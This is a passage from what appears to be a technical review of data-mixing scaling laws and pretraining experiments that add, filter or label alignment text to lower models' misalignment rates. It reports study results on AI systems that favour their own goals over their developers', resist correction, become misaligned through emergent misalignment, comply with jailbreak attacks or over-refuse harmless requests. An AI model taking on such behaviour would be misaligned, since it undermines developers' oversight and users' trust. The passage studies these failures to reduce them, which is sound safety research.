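The two families of formula differ most at the small weights where alignment text would be used. In the exponential law, the first 0.1% of a source lowers the loss by almost the same amount as the next 0.1%. In the laws of Shukor and colleagues, a source contributes $C_i r_i^{\gamma_i}$ to a sum, and if $\gamma_i$ is below 1, the first tokens add far more than later ones. With $\gamma_i = 0.5$, going from nothing to 0.1% adds as much as going from 0.1% to 0.4%.

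Both formulas can fit runs with large shares and still make very different predictions at 0.3%. The experiments of Shukor and colleagues cannot show which is right at that share, because every source in the mixtures they used for fitting had a share of at least 10%. RegMix covers smaller shares, but alignment text was not among its 17 sources. To estimate the effect of small shares of alignment text, a developer would need training runs at those shares, preferably spaced by ratio (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%) so that they do not cluster at the top of the range.

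### Why the laws fit and which sources help each other

The laws began as curves that happened to fit. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation based on treating knowledge as a large number of separate skills, some common and most rare. In their simplest model, the frequency of skills within a source follows a power law, and a model has room for only a limited number of skills. If it learns the skills of source $i$ up to rank $x_i$, the loss that remains on that source is

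$$c_i\, x_i^{-b_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the penalty for an unlearned skill and $b_i$ reflects how quickly skills become rare. Dai and Zheng assume that all sources share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, and have separate rare ones. Raising the weight of one source makes its rare skills more frequent in training, so the model learns more of them and leaves out rare skills from other sources. This is why the loss on one kind of text depends on the weights of all the others. A second effect is noise: a model learns a skill more precisely the more often it meets it, which moves the best weights towards sources that are hard to learn.

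Formulas built on these assumptions used fewer constants than earlier laws, fitted measured losses better, and predicted good mixtures for larger models. In a test with artificial data, the errors stayed low even when sources shared up to 40% of their rare skills.

If this picture holds for alignment text, the text's grammar and general knowledge take up no extra room in the model, and only its specialised content competes with rare knowledge of subjects such as mathematics. Adding more alignment text would also bring sharply diminishing returns. A model might learn a pattern that appears in every story, such as an AI system accepting correction, even from a small share of alignment text, and additional text would mostly teach rarer details. Dai and Zheng did not test alignment text, so this is an extrapolation.

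Other work has looked for sources that help each other. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the RegMix runs with a method from industrial statistics, where researchers have long studied recipes whose ingredients must add up to 100%. Their model of the expected loss is

$$\sum_i \beta_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, r_i r_j$$

A negative $\beta_{ij}$ means that two sources together lower the loss more than expected from their separate effects. With 17 sources there are 153 terms, and Mao and Du used a penalty that sets most of the weak ones to zero. Several sources that looked poor on their own were useful in combination, especially with web text. Mao and Du also chose the mixtures for the small runs more carefully, and in a simulation they recovered the right order with about a quarter fewer runs.

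Hamidieh and colleagues estimated similar pairings from their 52 openly available models, and the strongest were code with science and code with mathematics. Books and encyclopedias were associated with slower improvement on programming tests. In one group of models, removing code from the training data reduced the exponent that governs how fast programming performance improves with more data from 0.45 to 0.18. These estimates are associations, and they come from models whose mixtures vary in only a few independent ways.

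The helpful pairs can exist alongside the competition that Dai and Zheng describe if code, mathematics and science share more rare skills than most sources do. The pairings give developers a reason to cut tokens from sources that contribute little to others when adding alignment text. They don't show whether alignment text helps or hinders any source, because none of the eight categories in the study by Hamidieh and colleagues contains it.

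### Adding a safety outcome

The laws above predict loss or capability scores. Belenki and colleagues note that one set of proxy models can serve several objectives, so in principle a developer could also predict safety without new training. The developer would measure each proxy's misalignment rate and fit a second formula to the results.

Proxy models may be too small to measure safety. Researchers can measure loss on web text with a 1-million-parameter model, but such a model cannot follow a scenario about deception well enough for its choice of action to be informative. Larger proxies take much more compute. Belenki and colleagues put the usual number of proxy runs at 30 to 500. Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 GPU-hours for each full run, so even 30 runs of that size would take about 600,000 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues' main comparison has only two shares of alignment text,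 zero and about 1%, which are too few to determine the shape of a curve.

Loss on held-out alignment text measures how well a model predicts stories about well-behaved AI systems. Researchers can measure it on small models, but it is not a reliable substitute for testing behavior, because a model can predict such stories without behaving like the systems in them.

### Tracing the frontier

Once a developer has a predictor for every outcome, there are several ways to trace the frontier. The most common is scalarization with a weighted sum. For capability $C(r)$ and misalignment rate $M(r)$, the developer picks a number $\lambda \ge 0$ and finds the mixture that maximises

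$$C(r) - \lambda\, M(r)$$

The number $\lambda$ is how many points of capability the developer would give up to lower the misalignment rate by one point. Repeating the search with different values of $\lambda$ gives different points on the frontier. Work on capability already uses weighted sums, in which the loss on each kind of text has an importance weight.

Alternatively, the developer can set a capability floor $c$ and search for the mixture with the lowest misalignment rate among those with $C(r) \ge c$. Repeating the search with progressively lower values of $c$ traces the frontier. A floor is often easier to justify than an exchange rate, because a developer may know that a model must be at least as capable as its predecessor but not know how much capability a one-point reduction in misalignment is worth.

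Researchers can also skip scalarization, predict all outcomes for a very large number of mixtures, and delete every mixture that another one dominates. With fast predictors, this takes little compute. It becomes less useful as outcomes are added, because a mixture remains if it is best on just one outcome, and the remaining list becomes very long.

Weighted sums can miss points on the frontier however finely $\lambda$ varies. A loss that follows the exponential law with positive $k_i$ is convex in the mixture weights (the loss at an average of two mixtures is never higher than the average of their losses). If every outcome is such a loss, every frontier point minimises some weighted sum. Benchmark accuracy and misalignment rates aren't guaranteed to be convex. Belenki and colleagues mention that an S-shaped function of loss fits task accuracy better than a straight line, and S-shaped functions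 aren't convex.

### Six invented mixtures

The numbers in this example are invented. Capability is an average benchmark score.

| Mixture | Share of alignment text | Capability | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50.0 | 40% |
| B | 0.3% | 49.9 | 20% |
| C | 1% | 49.6 | 10% |
| D | 2% | 49.0 | 9.5% |
| E | 5% | 48.5 | 8% |
| F | 1%, all taken from mathematics | 48.8 | 10.5% |

Mixture C dominates F, with higher capability and a lower misalignment rate. Both contain the same amount of alignment text, so the difference comes entirely from which other sources were reduced to make room for it. A developer who tested only A and F would conclude that adding 1% alignment text lowers capability by 1.2 points, although two thirds of that loss was avoidable. The other five mixtures are all on the frontier.

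A weighted sum finds only four of them. It selects A when $\lambda$ is below 0.005, B between 0.005 and 0.03, C between 0.03 and 0.55, and E above 0.55. D scores higher than C only when $\lambda$ is above 1.2, because D gives up 0.6 points of capability to lower the misalignment rate by 0.5. It scores higher than E only when $\lambda$ is below 0.33. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects D.

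On a graph of capability against misalignment rate, D lies below the straight line between C and E. At D's misalignment rate of 9.5%, the line is at a capability of about 49.3, but D reaches only 49.0. No single mixture in the table reaches the line at that point. Averaging the mixture weights of C and E in a ratio of three to one gives 2% alignment text, which is D.

A capability floor of 49.5 leaves A, B and C, and selects C because it has the lowest misalignment rate of the three. A floor of 49.0 selects D, which no weighted sum could select. Floors can reach points in dents in the frontier, but they are sensitive to prediction errors near the limit. If the predictor underestimated C's capability by 0.2 points, C would fall below the floor of 49.5 and the developer would choose B, which has twice C's misalignment rate.

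If the capability scores have an error of half a point, A, B and C are indistinguishable in capability, because they span only 0.4 points. The developer could still choose C with some confidence, since its misalignment rate is a quarter of A's. But the results don't establish whether C's safety tax is 0.4 points, zero or slightly negative. Small errors also affect which mixtures appear to be on the frontier. If D's estimated misalignment rate were 10.1% instead of 9.5%, C would appear to dominate D.

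The last step of the procedure, confirmation with larger runs, matters most for close comparisons like these. A developer might use the predictions, which take little compute, to rule out F and similar mixtures, then train full-size models only on A, B and C.

### Two fine-tuning studies with safety as a source

The closest worked examples come from post-training, where runs take little enough compute that researchers can compare many mixtures. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of preference datasets, one of which taught helpfulness and another harmlessness. Each example in these datasets is a question with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

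They first train a specialist model on each dataset alone. A general model then learns from all the datasets, with most attention to the one on which it is furthest behind the specialist. Formally, if $\theta$ stands for the general model, $\theta_i$ for the specialist on dataset $D_i$ and $z$ for an example, they minimise

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta, z) - L(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

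Minimising the largest shortfall from a target is another form of scalarization, and it can reach points that a weighted sum misses. In the invented example, the target is the best value on each axis (a capability of 50.0 and a misalignment rate of 8%), and 1.5 points of misalignment count as equal to one point of capability. The largest shortfall is 1.0 for D, 1.33 for C and 1.5 for E, so the method selects D.

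The specialists showed a strong conflict. The harmlessness specialist scored 100% on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, but only 6.7% on AlpacaEval, which compares the helpfulness of answers. The helpfulness specialist scored 36.1% and 17.6%. Combining the data removed most of the conflict, though the result depended on the weights:

| Training method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | ToxiGen |
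|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 42.5% | 17.6% | 36.1% |
| Both datasets pooled | 41.2% | 6.9% | 99.99% |
| Equal sampling | 44.2% | 15.5% | 99.93% |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 44.6% | 16.9% | 99.99% |

A developer who had tried only pooling would have reported that safety data cuts helpfulness by half or more, but the last row shows a loss of 0.7 points on one test and a gain of 2 on another. The ToxiGen scores are all so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the mixtures on safety, and none of the benchmarks measured over-refusal.

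Corrado and colleagues also ran the experiment on helpfulness and coding data, with and without the harmlessness data. Under equal sampling, adding the harmlessness data lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 51.8% to 37.8%. With the reweighting version of AutoMixAlign, the score rose slightly, from 54.9% to 55.5%. The measured effect of a safety source on capability therefore depends heavily on how well the developer chooses the other weights.

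Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked with example conversations instead of preferences. Their formula for the loss on source $i$ is

$$L_i = C_i \left(N_i + k_i\, N_{\text{other}}^{\,\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of tokens from that source and $N_{\text{other}}$ the number from all the others. The term with $k_i$ counts how much the other sources are worth as a replacement. To fit it, they changed the amount of each source to a third, a half, twice and three times its original value. That gives five losses for five constants, so a close fit proves little. A comparison with trained models is more convincing: on mixtures of instructions, mathematics and code, their weights gave a perplexity on average only 0.66% above the best of 21 mixtures from a systematic search.

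They then applied the method to Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection with six categories, including safety. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the method raised the safety share from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut the mathematics share from 57.77% to 12.81%. Their safety score averages results on ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, the latter of which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Weights | Safety share | Safety score | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) |
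|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.65% | 47.4 | 86.1 | 65.3 | 44.5 |
| Equal number of examples | 6.04% | 51.8 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Equal number of tokens | 16.67% | 49.0 | 85.5 | 46.7 | 71.3 |
| Optimised | 25.25% | 52.7 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 68.3 |

The optimised weights raised the safety score by 5.3 points and the programming score by 23.8, and lowered mathematics by 5.7 and instruction following by 14.1. All six weights changed at once, so these changes do not measure the safety tax. Mathematics lost more than three quarters of its share, and most of what it lost did not go to safety. Li and colleagues suspect that instruction following fell because they had to repeat a small dataset many times.

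The safety score did not rise with the safety share either, since it was higher with 6% than with 17%. Perplexity on held-out safety text was also a poor guide. It was slightly worse with the optimised weights (2.231) than with the original ones (2.214), although the safety score had improved. On Orca, a collection with no safety category, the optimised weights lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 1.668 to 1.643, but its safety score fell from 51.1 to 44.3. A developer who chose the weights with the lower loss, measured on safety text for Tulu 3 or as an average for Orca, would have picked the model with the lower safety score in both cases.

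Neither study's weights transfer directly to pretraining. Both studies start with a model that already has general knowledge, so the safety data only has to change how the model uses it. A 25% share of safety data is feasible in a modest fine-tuning set, but 25% of a 500-billion-token pretraining budget would be 125 billion tokens of safety text. Li and colleagues found that the best weights changed even between budgets of 5 million and 200 million tokens. They also doubt that weights from small proxy models suit a larger model in fine-tuning, because each model starts from different pretraining data. Similarly, results from fine-tuning a model pretrained on one mixture cannot show what a different pretraining mixture would have done.

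Corrado and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply even to other forms of post-training. Their method would also be awkward in pretraining. A specialist trained only on alignment text would be a poor language model and a strange target, and training all the specialists takes as many steps as training the general model, which would double the compute needed. Both studies also test the model right after training on the safety data. The effect of alignment text in pretraining has to last through all the later stages, so the safety predictor for a pretraining mixture has to be fitted to models that have also been through post-training.

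## Experiments that add alignment text to pretraining

Fitting a data mixing law takes dozens of training runs, but researchers who add alignment-relevant data to pretraining have each done only a few. They compare models trained with and without such text, or with the text added early or late, so their results are separate points rather than a trade-off frontier. The two studies with the most detailed comparisons also added the text without deliberately reducing the amount of ordinary text. Where their models lost capability, the cause is more likely to be interference, the order of the data or chance than a reduction in ordinary text.

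### Adding about 1% of synthetic documents

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They then midtrained the models on another 50 billion tokens: 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection called ClimbMix, and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions, which made the models familiar with the test format.

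The questions that measure misalignment come in two sets, with 2,671 based on articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 based on a textbook. In one question, an AI system designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. For each question in the first set, language models wrote on average 2,815 documents about an AI system that faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and science fiction, and they often explain why the system rejected the other option. The textbook questions had no such documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations that the added text did not describe.

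The main treated model received 5 billion tokens of these documents during pretraining and 500 million during midtraining, about 1% of each stage. Two other models each received only 500 million tokens, one during midtraining and the other in a short extra stage after midtraining, together with 500 million tokens of replay. Tice and colleagues repeated all three treatments on a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. They also trained counterpart models on documents in which the AI system takes the misaligned action.

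The table gives misalignment rates. The last column is for models after post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

| Training data | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary, aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Ordinary, aligned documents in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
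| Ordinary, aligned documents in a final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Ordinary, misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions shows that the model did more than memorise answers. However, the held-out questions are still fairly similar to the other set, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both in the same two-choice format.

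Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering. Once the documents were in the mixture, adding filtering lowered the misalignment rate after post-training only from 9% to 7%, although it meant replacing more than 9% of the pretraining documents. A much smaller quantity of aligned text could work about as well. Before post-training, the two models with about a tenth of the aligned documents had lower misalignment rates than the model with all of them. After post-training, the final-stage model matched the model with all the documents. Most models also reached their final rate early in midtraining, so Tice and colleagues suggest that much less text might be enough.

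The content of the documents mattered a great deal. The researchers also tried two other kinds of alignment text at 1% to 2% of midtraining: public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character named with a newly invented token. Models trained on either kind did far worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the scenario documents. The researchers suggest that too many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or that the scenario documents worked well because they resembled the test. Under either explanation, the share of alignment text in a mixture is a poor guide to how much safety that text provides.

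Other results qualify the 9% figure. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same system prompt, so a developer can reach a low rate by other means. The aligned documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. Their effect did persist after harmless fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions.

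The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where a model trained on billions of tokens about misbehaving AI systems became less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when they added the misaligned documents only in midtraining or in the final stage, the misalignment rate after post-training was 42% to 43%, worse than the ordinary model's. Nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

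### Where the benchmark points were lost

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven capability benchmarks. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, they used ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (handling individual characters in words).

| Training data | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | MMLU | CUTE | PopQA | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
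| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Aligned documents in a final stage | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Filtered | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
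| Filtered, aligned throughout | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Filtered, aligned in midtraining | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Filtered, aligned in a final stage | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
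| Misaligned documents in a final stage | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The model trained with aligned documents throughout scored an average of 4.6 points lower across the seven benchmarks. More than two-thirds of the total loss came from ARC Easy and PIQA, where scores fell by 11 points each. Scores fell by 5 points on GSM8K, 2 each on MMLU and CUTE, and 1 on PopQA, and did not fall on IFEval.

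This pattern would be odd for a general loss of ability. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores about 0.50, and the treated model scored only 0.55. Yet the same model stayed within 2 points of the ordinary one on MMLU, which is harder and has four options. The added documents may have changed how the model answers some kinds of question more than they changed what it knows.

The loss also doesn't rise consistently with the amount of alignment text. On average, the model with 5.5 billion tokens of documents lost more than the two with 500 million, which lost 2.1 and 1.9 points. On MMLU, however, the first model lost 2 points and the other two lost 6 each. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, which is fair for the first model but not for the other two. If alignment text were crowding out factual knowledge, eleven times as much of it should not lower the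 MMLU score by only a third as much, unless its position in training matters far more than its quantity.

The mirror-image models help to separate the effect of the documents' message from the effect of adding synthetic documents. They received the same amount of text at the same stages and in similar styles, but the AI systems in it behaved in the opposite way. They scored 0.54, 0.58 and 0.63 on PIQA, nearly the same as the models with aligned documents (0.55, 0.58 and 0.63), so the good behaviour of the AI systems in the aligned documents did not cause the lower PIQA scores. Misaligned documents throughout training lowered the average by 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 for aligned documents, so at face value only 1.3 of the 4.6 points depend on how the AI systems behaved.

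The result on MMLU is the opposite. Misaligned documents added late left the score almost unchanged, at 0.53 and 0.52, whereas aligned documents at the same stages lowered it to 0.47. On the filtered corpus, however, the same aligned documents at the same stages lowered the score by only 1 point, so the aligned message itself may not be what damages factual knowledge when it comes late.

For the filtered models, adding aligned documents throughout lowered the average by 1.1 points, compared with 4.6 on the ordinary corpus. ARC Easy and PIQA each rose by a point, and GSM8K fell by 11. Adding the documents in midtraining raised the average by 0.6 points. No simple account of interference predicts that the same documents would damage physical reasoning on one corpus and mathematics on another, but large chance variation between runs would produce this sort of pattern.

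Tice and colleagues suspect that DCLM's tuning to several of these benchmarks and the reshuffled order of the data contributed to the losses. The four benchmarks involved in the tuning (MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA) account for 29 of the 32 points lost, which fits the tuning explanation. But filtering replaced more than 9% of the tuned corpus, a much larger change than adding 1%, and lowered the total score on those four benchmarks by only 3 points.

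Reshuffling could have affected only the model trained with the documents throughout, because the two models given the documents late started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the ordinary model. Those two still lost 6 points on MMLU.

Displacement explains even less, since Tice and colleagues list the documents as an addition to the ordinary text. The appendices describe replacing text only in the filtered corpus. However, the training settings give the length of pretraining as 500 billion tokens and don't mention the extra 5 billion, so it is not certain that the runs were longer. If they were not, the documents displaced about 1% of the web text, which the loss law predicts would raise the loss by 0.0004 to 0.0006 nats. Such a small change could hardly lower the ARC Easy score by 11 points.

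Generating the alignment text cost little compared with training. Tice and colleagues paid commercial services about $500 per billion tokens and estimate that each model cost $35,000 to train. At $500 per billion, the 5.5 billion tokens of alignment text used to train the main treated model would cost about $2,750, or 8% of the training cost, and a developer could reuse them in later models.

### Reflections inside ordinary documents

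Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put alignment text inside ordinary documents instead of adding separate ones. They hypothesize that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of speaker and that post-training assembles the assistant from them, so they tried to provide a suitable speaker before post-training. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents, guided by a "constitution" of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and harm. A special marker precedes each reflection, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversation.

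They annotated 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. This set contains every document that an automatic classifier rated as harmful, plus a random sample of benign documents with the same total number of tokens. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents to which the classifier had given its most severe rating, it confirmed that rating for fewer than 3% and judged 61% to be benign. The reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion, so they added only 0.55% to the training mixture.

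The experiment is designed so that reflections do not displace ordinary text. In every run, each of the selected documents has its own window of about 2,048 tokens, with 128 positions reserved for a reflection and left empty in the control run. The model cannot attend to a reflection when it predicts the rest of the document, and the position numbers continue as though the reflection were not there. The early-reflection model and its control therefore train on the same ordinary text in the same order, and the reflections can affect predictions of that text only by changing the model's parameters. This is a cleaner test of interference than the comparison by Tice and colleagues, in which the order of the data also changed.

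The reserved space increases the computation needed for training. An annotated window contains 1,041 tokens of text on average, about half of what it could hold. Based on Minder and colleagues' counts, training goes through roughly 10% more windows than it would if all the text were densely packed. The comparison between the models doesn't show this increase because the control has it too. A developer who normally packs text densely would notice it, although better packing could presumably remove most of it.

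The researchers trained five models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and five with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, one model was the control and another was not trained on the documents rated harmful. The third had reflections throughout pretraining, the fourth only in midtraining, and the fifth in both. For the midtraining reflections, the researchers showed the model the annotated documents again but trained it only to predict the reflections. The third and fourth models learned from the same tokens overall, so comparing them tests the effect of timing.

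#### Safety gains, early and late

All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. A language model had rewritten the answers in these conversations to match the speaker in the reflections. At the larger size, the model with early reflections chose the action that followed the constitution in 66.7% of test questions, compared with 55.2% for the control. Guessing would give 25%. On a separate set of moral dilemmas about AI systems, its misalignment rate was 18.2 percentage points lower than the control's. Late reflections did not lower the misalignment rate there.

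The attack success rate followed a different pattern. Over eight tests, all three models with reflections resisted harmful requests better than the control and the filtered model, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. The safety outcomes also conflict, since the control was the least misaligned of the five models in dilemmas about whether an AI system should accept correction from humans.

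The gains depend on model size and post-training. At 1.7 billion parameters, early reflections lowered the misalignment rate on the dilemmas by only 2.2 points. An experiment at that size alone would have found almost no benefit on the dilemmas, so small proxy models can be misleading when used to predict safety. Before post-training, the early model and the control differed by only 2.8 points on both the constitution test and the dilemmas. The model with both early and late reflections had an attack success rate of 12% when post-training used the rewritten answers and 39% when it used the originals. The method therefore also requires preparing post-training data that matches the pretraining mixture.

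The results on timing seem to contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents worked about as well as early ones. This may be partly because the tests differed. The scenario documents closely resembled the test questions, while none of the reflections were aimed at the moral dilemmas. A model might learn how to act in a familiar scenario from brief, late exposure but need much longer to acquire values that it applies elsewhere. The late training text also differed, with whole documents in one study and mainly short comments in the other. No experiment has yet tried both kinds of text both early and late.

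#### Over-refusal and capability

Minder and colleagues measured over-refusal on two collections of harmless requests that sound sensitive. The five models had similar rates at both sizes, so the safer ones did not get their results by refusing more. In further experiments at the smaller size, variants of the method refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless requests, compared with 33.2% for SafeLM, an earlier model trained on rewritten and labelled text.

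For capability, they used eleven benchmarks, including five of the seven that Tice and colleagues used. Scores were broadly similar across the five models, before and after post-training and at both sizes. They scored ARC Easy and PIQA without the usual conversation format, even for post-trained models, because the format can put a model into an assistant mode that makes comparisons between models unfair. This problem may explain why Tice and colleagues' model with aligned documents throughout lost 11 points on each of these two benchmarks, though only rerunning their tests without the conversation format could settle it.

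Scores were similar except for a small drop in capability in the two larger models with late reflections. The drop did not appear at the smaller size. Minder and colleagues suggest that it is due to either random variation or a trade-off in capacity, in which the model represents the desired speaker with parameters that would otherwise hold factual knowledge.

The capacity explanation has two problems. The smaller model has less capacity, so it should get worse first, although it trained on about a fifth as many reflections and fewer tokens per parameter, so it may have used less of its capacity. The more serious problem is that the early model learned from the same reflections without a comparable drop. If representing the speaker takes up capacity, it should do so no matter when in training the reflections appear.

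The training schedule is another possible cause of the drop. Late reflections changed the final stage, in which the learning rate falls to zero and a model normally consolidates what it has learned from ordinary text. At the larger size, this stage lasted 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000, and in annotated windows the model trained only on a short comment. A control that kept the long final stage but replaced the reflections with neutral comments could show whether the schedule caused the drop.

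Minder and colleagues trained a model with short, neutral summaries of the documents in place of the reflections, though only at the smaller size and only early in training. This model followed the constitution about as often as the control, so the gain on that test came from the content of the reflections and not from interrupting documents with extra text. Comparing the capabilities of the summary and reflection models would be the most direct test of whether moral content interferes with other learning.

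The researchers used about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate the reflections, about twice the 6,300 they used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The computation needed to generate reflections depends on how much text the developer annotates, not on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller fraction of the total for a large model. Several models can also share the same reflections. Even so, the 0.55% of added tokens greatly understates the extra computation this experiment required.

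### A safety label after every segment

Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), added much shorter text at much closer intervals. They argue that making all the training data safe is not enough, because a model can combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, therefore teaches the model to check the text it has just read or written.

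They divide each document into segments, use a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters to classify each segment as safe or unsafe, and insert a brief label after it. If the segment is unsafe, the label also names the type of harm, such as violence, and they add an end-of-text marker after the label so that the model learns to stop when it detects unsafe content. They label the segments of example answers in post-training data in the same way, and begin each answer with a judgement of the user's request.

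In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the method improved the classification of unsafe text. It also substantially reduced the success of attacks that use clever prompts or fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Li, Tang and colleagues then built an artificial environment in which a model can easily generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour. The labels prevented this behaviour better than filtering or rewriting the data did. This result supports their argument about the limits of safe data, but it can't show how common the problem is in real corpora, because the environment was designed to contain it.

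The effect on the mixture depends on the length of the segments. If a label takes $k$ tokens and a segment has $\ell$, labels make up a share

$$s = \frac{k}{k + \ell}$$

of all tokens. With a label of five tokens, for example, the share is 4.8% for segments of 100 tokens and 1% for segments of 500. Under a fixed budget, every source loses the same fraction of its tokens, so the labels displace text proportionally and leave the balance between web text, code and mathematics unchanged. The labels probably teach the model little that helps it predict ordinary text, so the pessimistic estimate from the loss law, 0.002 to 0.003 nats for a share near 5%, may be closer to the truth here than for stories or reflections.

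Labels also add overhead after training, because the model keeps writing them in its answers. With five-token labels and 100-token segments, every answer would be about 5% longer. In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax, which the developer bears each time someone uses the model. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues add no such overhead.

### Costs and gains side by side

The table compares each treated model with its own control after post-training. Under a fixed token budget, alignment text would also displace other pretraining data, which would add a further, probably small, loss to any shown in the table. For the models of Tice and colleagues, the safety column gives the misalignment rate on article questions with the system prompt, and the capability column gives the average change over seven benchmarks, calculated from the rounded scores. The control for the filtered models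 with aligned documents is the filtered model without them. The rows for Minder and colleagues describe the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Treatment | Alignment text added | Ordinary tokens displaced | Safety change | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% | None listed | 34% to 9% | −4.6 points |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | 0.5 billion, about 1% of the stage | None listed | 34% to 14% | −2.1 points |
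| Tice and colleagues, final stage | 0.5 billion, half of the stage | None | 34% to 9% | −1.9 points |
| Tice and colleagues, filtered, throughout | 5.5 billion, about 1% | None listed | 28% to 7% | −1.1 points |
| Tice and colleagues, filtered, midtraining | 0.5 billion, about 1% of the stage | None listed | 28% to 13% | +0.6 points |
| Tice and colleagues, filtered, final stage | 0.5 billion, half of the stage | None | 28% to 12% | −0.1 points |
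| Minder and colleagues, early | 2.7 billion, 0.55% | None | Misalignment rate on dilemmas 18.2 points lower; lower attack success rate | Broadly similar |
| Minder and colleagues, late | 2.7 billion | None | No improvement on dilemmas; lower attack success rate | Small drop |
| Minder and colleagues, early and late | 2.7 billion, shown twice | None | Improvement on dilemmas; lower attack success rate | Small drop |

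## Experiments that remove, rewrite or label harmful text

A developer can change the harmful text already in a corpus instead of adding alignment-relevant data. Usually, a classifier first scores each document for how harmful it looks. A filter deletes the documents that score above a chosen threshold, while other methods rewrite or label them.

### The threshold as a control over the mixture

A filter threshold is a one-dimensional control over mixture weights. Suppose a developer sorts the corpus into bins by harm score, where bin $j$ has score $s_j$ and holds a share $p_j$ of the tokens. If the developer deletes everything that scores $t$ or more, the weights of the bins become

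$$w_j(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_j}{\sum_{k:\, s_k < t} p_k} & \text{if } s_j < t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ empties another bin and enlarges the remaining bins in proportion. A developer can produce a trade-off curve by training a model at each of several thresholds and plotting capability against harmful behaviour.

The slope of the curve depends on the documents near the threshold. If deleting them lowers capability by $a$ points and the harm measure by $b$ points, the model loses $a/b$ points of capability for each point of harm reduction. With a good classifier, this ratio starts low, because the highest-scoring documents are the most harmful, and rises as the threshold reaches ordinary text.

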